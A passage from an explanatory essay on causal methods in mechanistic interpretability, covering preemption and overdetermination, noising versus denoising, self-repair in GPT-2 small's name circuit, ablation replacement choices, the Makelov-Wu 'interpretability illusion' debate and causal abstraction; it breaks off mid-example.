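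The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, relies mainly on circuit faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Gradient-based methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. In 2026 *The Tangled Web They Weave* compared the links it found with those found by ACDC and two gradient methods, and the results agreed wherever both methods being compared could represent a link. This is a weak test because the networks had only about a dozen neurons.

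## Is a component a cause if removing it changes nothing?

When ACDC worked through the toy network in the wrong order, it deleted the connection from X to M because the backup unit kept the output at 1. Removing the idle unit R also leaves the output at 1. But in the normal run M produced the output and R did nothing, so a good test for causes should distinguish M from R.

### Two rocks and a burning forest

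*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repeats a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect and stops a backup from producing it. Lawyers ask whether harm would have happened "but for" somebody's act, and by that test Suzy did not break the bottle.

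In overdetermination, two causes are each enough to produce the effect, and neither stops the other. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Here too, removing one cause changes nothing, but both contributed to the fire.

The toy network is a case of preemption. Halpern's equation for Billy's rock has the same form as the equation for the backup unit. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit, and B is 1 if X is 1 and M isn't.

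Mueller expects redundant causes to be much more common in neural networks than in everyday life, because each layer has many units working at once and developers can often delete much of a trained model without hurting its performance. But he noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so removing any one of them changes the result.

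### Noising, denoising and interaction

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. To find out how much the aspirin matters, we could give patients the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, and see how much of the benefit disappears. Or we could withhold the drug, give them as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, and see how much of the benefit appears.

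In a network, these two experiments are noising and denoising. Let 1 be the normal input and 0 the altered one, and write Y(1, M(0)) for the output on input 1 when M has the value it takes on input 0. Then:

noising effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

denoising effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction measures how much the effect of M depends on the rest of the network. The total effect of changing the input is the sum of the denoising effect, the interaction, and the direct effect Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), which bypasses M.

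James Robins and Sander Greenland defined effects of this kind in 1992, and Pearl later renamed them "natural" effects, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) recounts. The new name has caused some confusion. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising effect, but *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) use the term for the noising effect.

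Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, taking it away from the treated patient removes the whole benefit, so the noising effect is 1. Giving aspirin without the drug has no benefit, so the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is 1.

Such effects are hard to measure in medicine. Robins and Greenland pointed out that one would have to test the same patients twice, because nobody knows how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. Activation patching removes this obstacle for networks.

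Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. They changed a single pronoun in each sentence from "she" to "he". According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Vig's team found that noising and denoising gave nearly the same result across attention heads, and their framework assumed no interaction.

That assumption fails in the toy network. Changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. If we set M to 0 when the input is 1, the backup unit keeps the output at 1, so M has a noising effect of 0. If we set M to 1 when the input is 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, so M has a denoising effect of 1. The table gives the other results and those for the forest fire, where the altered case has neither lightning nor a match.

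| | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M and B together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lightning, if either cause is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Lightning, if the fire needs both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who only removes components one at a time would conclude that M matters as little as R, because M's two effects on the output cancel. The faithfulness condition assumes that such cancellation never happens. Denoising distinguishes M from R, but it doesn't distinguish B from R, because B is 0 on both inputs and copying a 0 over a 0 changes nothing. To find B, we have to remove M first. Removing B as well then lowers the output from 1 to 0.

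Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if either removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. Under this rule M counts as a cause, but so can components that did not cause the behaviour. In the bottle example, suppose nobody throws in the altered case. Suzy's throw and Billy's throw then both have a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so the rule counts both as causes, although Billy's rock never touched the intact bottle. Denoising shows what a component can do on the altered input, but something else may have prevented it from having that effect on the normal input.

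### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues' circuit for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In the class name "S-inhibition", the S stands for the subject of the sentence, John.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
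| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one, which also reveals its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, use this information to make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
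| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but push them down |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to produce the right name when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what one head sends along chosen connections and keeps the other heads at their normal values. They found, for example, that the S-inhibition heads send two signals: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. The position signal had the larger effect.

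This circuit alone kept 87% of the model's lead for the right name. After ablating the name movers, the researchers repeated the path patching to find the heads that took over, and labelled the eight with the most direct influence as backups. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. These heads do not all have the same normal function, so "backup name mover" describes what they contribute after an ablation.

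### How networks compensate for a missing part

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found evidence that dropout is not the full explanation. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

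Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this happens for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the logit rose when they ablated a head with a positive direct effect.

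Part of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before a network converts the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. A head whose output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream larger, so removing the head makes the divisor smaller. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which 0.5 comes from one head, and removing that head makes everything that remains 2% larger. The logit is then 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair.

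Another part of self-repair comes from heads that oppose the right answer less strongly after the ablation. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small normally make the right name less likely. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair after somebody ablates the name movers. A head that stops opposing the answer is unlike Billy, whose rock was already on its way. Self-repair is therefore good evidence that an ablation can understate what a component does, but poor evidence that the network has a spare copy of that component.

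### Why noising and denoising disagree

In a transformer, each component's output mixes in the residual stream with everything that arrived by other routes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call those other routes the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. Patching the head leaves the bypass unchanged, and later layers respond to the two together. Noising a component therefore includes any interaction with its bypass, while denoising leaves that interaction out.

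A small example shows what determines the size of the interaction. Let a component add m to the stream and the bypass add b, and let the output be (m + b)². Suppose that both m and b are 0 on the altered input. The noising effect is then (m + b)² − b² and the denoising effect is m², so the interaction is 2mb. If the normal input makes both equal to 1, the interaction is 2, but if it makes both 0.1, the interaction is only 0.02. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved the general version:

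interaction = δ_M × H × δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and in the bypass, and H, which was 2 in the example, is the average curvature of the later computation. In a real network, the changes are lists of numbers and H is a matrix. The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if the later layers just add the two effects.

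This explains why the choice of altered prompt matters so much. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by each effect and compared the rankings. For a grammar task in which the two prompts differed by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the task with two names, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three random names. In larger models, the correlation was 0.15 with random names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for a task about completing years (GPT-2 XL).

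Some of the difference between the two rankings may come from heads that hardly matter, since small errors can change their order. But the rankings also differ on the main heads in the circuit, as these averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts show. The first number in each head's name is its layer, and each effect is a change in the correct name's lead.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
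|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 is much like M. It ranks first by denoising, but removing it has little effect because the rest of the network compensates. Removing 9.6 even increases the lead. Mueller wrote that simple ablations would reveal the active cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That holds only if the backup compensates incompletely. For these heads, the rest of the network compensates enough to hide most of the effect or reverse it.

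Head 5.5 is more like the aspirin, which worked only together with the drug. It helps detect that a name occurs twice, but copying its activation alone into a prompt with three different names has almost no effect. A researcher who used only denoising would miss most of the heads that detect the repetition.

Choosing prompts with little interaction does not solve the problem. If the altered prompt only swaps Mary and John, one name still occurs twice, so noising no longer reveals the heads that detect the repetition. Head 5.5 ranks second out of 144 heads by noising when the altered prompt uses random names, but falls out of the top 26 when it swaps the names.

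Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked networks that other researchers had built from short programs to test circuit-finding methods. They found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 networks. A method could therefore do well on these tests and still fail on a trained language model.

### Removing the whole circuit, and then everything

Components that researchers remove together also interact. Ablating all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the whole model's heads also had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

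The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. They helped while the circuit was intact, and ablating them lowered the lead by 1.44. After the circuit was removed, they pushed towards the wrong name, so ablating them raised the lead by 1.08. Whether these heads are a cause of the right answer or an obstacle to it therefore depends on which other components are active.

Partial redundancy also appears in the task about years, where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score for later years by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates their importance.

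### Lewis: a chain of dependence

Lewis held that a cause need only be connected to its effect by a chain of dependence. The toy network already has such a chain from M to Y through B, but only if the effect is that Y is exactly 1, since activating B as well would make it 2. To avoid this complication, let the effect be that Y is not 0. That chain then disappears, and there is no other. But suppose we add a relay unit N between M and the output:

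M = X, N = M, B = X(1 − M), Y = N + B

On input 1, N would have been 0 without M. If N had been 0 while M was still 1, the backup would have stayed at 0, and Y would have been 0 too. Both links in the chain from M to Y hold, so M is a cause of the output. No such chain leads from R to Y.

The chain works only because the backup depends on M, not on the relay. If B were X(1 − N), setting N to 0 would activate the backup, and Y would no longer depend on N. The bottle example has this structure. Even if somebody catches Suzy's rock just before it hits, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle, so adding more stages to her rock's flight doesn't help.

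A transformer provides a suitable relay, because a head's contribution stays in the residual stream until the end. If we subtract it after the last layer, the later heads have already run, so the change in the output shows what the head contributed directly (apart from the final rescaling). This measurement finds the name movers but misses heads like 5.5, which act through other heads. Those heads need a separate test for each link in the chain.

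### Halpern and Pearl: hold the backup at its actual value

Halpern and Pearl defined what it takes for one event to be the actual cause of another, meaning the cause in a particular case. Under Halpern's 2015 version, C is a cause of E if three conditions hold:

1. Both C and E actually happened.
2. There is a change to C that would have prevented E, if we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
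3. No smaller part of C is enough to meet the first two conditions.

On input 1, the backup unit was actually at 0. If we hold it there and set M to 0, Y falls to 0, so M is a cause of the output. R is not a cause, because Y stays the same when we change R, whatever else we hold fixed. Under the same definition, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking and Billy's is not. Billy's rock did not actually hit, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. But Suzy's rock did hit, so the bottle breaks without Billy's throw, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

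Path patching follows the same idea. When researchers change what a name mover sends to the output and keep the other heads at their normal values, the backups cannot respond. This is why Wang and colleagues could find the name movers even though ablating them made so little difference.

Researchers still have to choose what to hold fixed. In the version of the toy network with a relay, holding N at 1 would hide the effect of M completely. Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which variables the model includes. If lightning and a match are each enough to burn down the forest, Halpern's definition counts the two together as the cause and the lightning as only part of it. If we add variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, from the match alone or from both, the lightning becomes a cause by itself.

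In a harder case for the definition, a bodyguard puts an antidote in somebody's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the drinker would have died without the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison.

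Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. By that standard, his definition is good for explaining how a network produced a particular answer. It is bad for predicting what will happen if somebody deletes the component, because the backups can then respond. The noising effect is the right measure for that prediction, even when it is zero.

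### Testing sets of components

Another remedy is to remove components in sets, as we did with M and B. Wang and colleagues required a complete circuit to pass tests of this kind. For every set of heads in the circuit, removing the set from the circuit should have about the same result as removing it from the whole model. If the model had two parallel circuits that each produced the answer, and a researcher had found only one, that circuit would fail the test. Removing all its heads would leave nothing of the circuit, while the whole model would still give the right answer through the other one.

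Testing sets of heads is difficult because there are so many of them. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million sets, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Redundancy makes this worse, because the smallest set that matters may be large. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, no single voter made the difference, but any of the 24,310 possible groups of eight among the winner's voters could have reversed the result by switching sides.

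Wang and colleagues could therefore test only a sample of the sets. Their circuit passed when they chose sets at random or removed one class of heads at a time. They then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the mismatch most, and found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original lead. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them. So the circuit is incomplete, and the tests based on their own classes of heads did not reveal this.

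Mueller points out that preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. A researcher can ablate the components already found and search again, which is how the backup name movers were discovered. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to start from.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interactions to narrow the search, but a head's interaction with the rest of the model does not show which heads it backs up. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had negative interactions, as one would expect of spare copies, yet removing the name movers hardly changed the backups' effects. Another backup, 10.2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone, a change that was detected only by removing the heads together.

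## Do forced activations show what a network does on its own?

To find the backup unit in the toy network, we had to set M to 0 while the input was 1. The network never enters that state by itself, because M copies the input. The result follows from the network's equations, but we may learn little from it about how the network reaches its answers when nobody interferes.

Overwriting an activation meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention if the claim is about the activation's numerical value. But most claims are about the information an activation carries, such as which name occurs twice. A patch meant to change that information may change other things too, or affect the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call the assumption that patching activates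 no dormant parallel circuit "pathway exclusivity". They found that researchers almost never state this assumption.

### What to put in a component's place

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average over reference inputs and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation, another name for activation patching, replaces the variation with the variation from a different input.

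Suppose an attention head outputs 11 on one input, 9 on another and 10 on average. To test the head on the first input, zero ablation replaces the 11 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 10, and resample ablation replaces it with the 9 from the other input. If a later layer depends only on whether the head's output is above 5, only zero ablation changes the result. The head would then seem important, although its output is always above 5 and so gives the later layer no information about the input.

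In the toy network, the three methods give different outputs when applied to M on input 0. Zero ablation leaves M at 0, so the output stays 0. Mean ablation sets M to its average, 1/2, which gives an output of 1/2. Resampling gives M its value from input 1, so the output is 1. Mean ablation and resampling both create states that the network cannot reach by itself, because M is never 1/2 in a normal run and is 1 in some normal runs but never when the input is 0.

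*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents that well-known work on circuits has used different replacements for activations, and the choice can change the result a lot. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else, and the share of predictions that survived varied by thirty points depending on the replacement. Replacing activations with zero gave the best scores because it also removes the components that push against the right answer, which can give that answer a higher logit than it has in the intact model.

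*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar effect. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, zeroing all heads except those with near-zero scores preserved 44% of the accuracy, not far below the 57% preserved by keeping only the circuit. But zeroing the heads with near-zero scores lowered accuracy by only 4%, compared with 35% for zeroing the circuit.

The choice also affects which circuits and components researchers find:

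- **Specialised circuits.** In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one group of inputs seemed to work best on that group. With resampling, this advantage was statistically significant in every model. With averages it was significant in none, and with zeros it vanished, even reversing in two models.
- **Backup heads.** *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. This put a backup head above another head 60% of the time with zeros, 69% with resampling and 75% with averages, where chance is 50%. A ranking that took account of which other heads were missing reached 94% to 97% with every replacement.

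So some of the disagreement between methods comes from testing one component at a time, and better replacement values alone would not remove it.

Resampling is usually the best choice for testing a claim about the information a head carries, since it preserves the head's usual level and inserts a value the head really produces. Setting the head's output to zero is better for predicting the effect of deleting the head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another option, which is to use the constant that harms the model's performance least. This avoids counting damage that comes only from a badly chosen constant.

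### A perfect score from two units that do no work

Patching along a direction can mislead researchers even when every value comes from a real run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output equals its input. The first unit copies the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third carries the input to the output.

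Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units:

1. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5).
2. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base measures 1/√2 along it and the source 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Adding that much of the direction to the base means adding (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
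4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now gives the output it would give for an input of 5. The same happens for any other pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run. Of the two units, only the first differs between the inputs, but the patch adds half of that difference to the second. If we copy both units from the source in full, the state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

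### The same effect in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They chose the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read the position signal from those heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They also tried each direction without its disconnected part, which is the part that doesn't affect the layer's output in the MLP's case and the part that the name movers don't read in the stream's.

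| Patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. The direction in the stream passes every test and closely matches the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and that direction cannot be evidence of anything the MLP learned.

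They expect misleading directions in every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. Some of these will correlate with the signal, and some direction that does affect the output will be able to reproduce the signal's effect.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP's hidden activations could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the patch left out the disconnected part of that direction, which has no effect on the MLP's output.

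This helps to explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer, also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a range of middle layers, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention depends almost entirely on its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

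### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these effects reflect how a network spreads information over its units, and they argue that the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use the third unit of the small network as their example, which everybody agrees produces the output. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of the unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test.

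That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shorter length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' formula uses directions of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. But (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because its connected part also points along (0, 2, 1). So Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here, though not quite for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 connected dimensions instead of one. The results for the whole MLP and for random weights don't depend on the test.

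Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They got almost the same accuracies, about 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP, and interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove half of a tiny lead without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often carry the same signal, so a component that shifts half of the lead matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

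Wu and colleagues object that the experiment on facts fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just return the source's answer. This criticism is fair, but it also supports the warning that a high score can come from a direction that explains nothing.

### What would make an explanation correct?

For Wu and colleagues, a high-level model explains a network to the extent that the two match under the interventions performed. They point out that we can describe the small network with rotated axes, so that it computes

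y = x − x + x

In this formula, the direction (1, 1, 0) is the first x and the third unit is the last x. Both copy the input, so by their standard it is correct to align the high-level variable with either one.

Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to identify the parts that produce the answer in a normal run. They admit they have no general definition of a true explanation, and that the choice of axes in their small network is arbitrary. But in GPT-2, a rotation that made the misleading direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. They object to that mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

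They also consider whether the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. They think this unlikely because every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Their argument is convincing for claims about normal operation, particularly given the result with random weights. Wu and colleagues' standard is enough for someone who only wants to control the output. However, checking for dormant parts does not catch every misleading direction, because the directions in *Parasite Features* change the output through a part that is active in normal runs.

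### Activations outside the natural range

In the small network, interchange interventions can produce states that no input produces. The network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), but (3, 2, 1) does not, and neither does (1, 0, 5), which results from patching only the third unit. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay "by construction" among the states that inputs can produce, which they say are the states we should study.

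Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exchanging unit values between natural states usually produces a state outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1. If we take the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. An exchange is certain to stay within the natural range only if every value of each unit can occur with every combination of values of the others.

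Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations in Llama models, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. They tested adding a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. For all three, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this alone does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

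They call a divergence harmless if it has no effect on the later computation that a claim is about. The state (1, 0, 5) is an example, because only the first unit has an unnatural value for an input of 5, and that unit is disconnected. They call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, as (3, 2, 1) does by activating the second unit. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about a layer in between.

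In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A when a score is above zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations for two class B examples makes the network classify both as A. For one of them, however, the whole score comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. In an extended version, the same change produces class A in some contexts but an unexpected class C in others. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would not see the class C results.

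Their remedy changes how researchers search for directions. They average the natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce, and penalise the search for ending up far from this average. We can see what this does in the small network, where the natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5):

| Direction | Patched state | Output | Distance from (5, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 4.9 |
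| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The penalty would rule out the misleading direction, but it would rank (1, 0, 1) above the third unit alone, even though half of that direction is the disconnected first unit. So a patch that looks natural does not show which unit affects the output.

In a Llama model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained the search on the penalty alone, and the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes the search had not seen, where differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the test on unseen classes used only a small artificial problem. Grant and colleagues also say that less divergence does not rule out hidden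 pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

Other researchers check whether a patch merely disrupts the model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each push with random pushes of the same size. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that interventions on Google's Gemma 3 moved activations about equally far at two neighbouring token positions, but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. These checks are good evidence against general disruption, but they don't rule out a dormant pathway, because a misleading direction also has a specific effect that a random push would lack.

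Steering can also work better when it keeps activations closer to those the network produces on its own. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's activations followed a curve as the average of the distribution it was predicting changed. Pushing the activations in a straight line produced predictions with the wrong shape, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions closer to the target.

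### Should causal knowledge cover states that never occur?

If we accepted only evidence from states the network can reach, we would avoid all these problems, but we couldn't always tell which unit the output depends on. The first and third units of the small network are equal on every input, so no reachable state shows which of them matters to the output, just as with M and R in the toy network. We find out by comparing the unreachable states (5, 0, 1), where the output is 1, and (1, 0, 5), where it is 5.

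Modularity holds for a network's activations, so there is a definite answer about what would happen if they were forced, as there is in Woodward's example of the moon's pull.

That answer may still describe something the network never does. The second unit would change the output if it were activated, but no input activates it. It therefore makes sense to force activations to find out which parts can affect the output, and to record normal runs to find out which of those parts vary with the input. Forcing activations rules out the first unit, recording normal runs rules out the second, and the third passes both checks.

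Whether a part is dormant also depends on the inputs. Makelov and colleagues define a dormant direction relative to a particular distribution of inputs, so a direction that is dormant in sentences about Mary and John may be active on other inputs. Researchers can ignore such a direction when studying how a model usually answers, but not when checking whether any prompt could get past its refusals. Even then, they would have to find a prompt that activates it.

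## Is there one correct causal description of a network?

In the dispute over the three-unit network, two directions gave perfect scores for the same high-level variable, and the two sides disagreed about whether both could be correct. Philosophers had already faced an extreme version of this problem with Putnam's early condition for running a program. Even a rock would satisfy it, because somebody could pair the rock's states with the program's steps afterwards.

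Chalmers's requirement that the object's parts have the same causal relations as the computation's parts also covers cases that never occur. The circuit with three equality gates has 16 possible inputs, so an object that implements it and receives one of them must also be one that would have handled the other 15 correctly. A pairing based on what a rock did in one afternoon doesn't specify what the rock would have done with any other input.

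Chalmers's answer excludes the rock only if we limit what counts as a part. If any property of the whole rock can count as a part, however contrived, somebody can invent parts that seem to have the right causal relations.

### One circuit in two sets of variables

Even with sensible parts, there may be more than one way to divide up a system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the equality circuit, which computes B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄] and C = [B₁ = B₂]. A second circuit also compares the first two inputs, but it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and then copies it to the output:

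D₁ = [A₁ = A₂], D₂ = [[A₁ = A₂] = [A₃ = A₄]], C = D₂

We can translate the second circuit into the first without losing anything. B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Yet the two circuits disagree about whether the first comparison is a cause of the answer, as we can see on the input 1, 1, 1, 0:

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0, C = 0 |
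| First comparison set to 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, **C = 1** | D₁ = 0, D₂ = 0, **C = 0** |

The disagreement arises because setting B₁ leaves B₂ unchanged, while setting D₁ leaves D₂ unchanged. In the first circuit's variables, setting D₁ to 0 changes B₁ from 1 to 0 and B₂ from 0 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

### A proof that any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, on all interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

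- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that would produce it, even if no input leads to that state.
- The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
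- The network gives the right answers.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the second one almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network stores two inputs, A and B, in two units, h₁ and h₂. It outputs 1 if h₁ is above 1/2, and so its output is always A. The following algorithm also outputs A, but in a roundabout way:

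V ← A AND B, Y ← V OR (A AND NOT B)

The network never computes A AND B. We can still build a map under which it seems to:

1. Number the network's four natural states: (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4.
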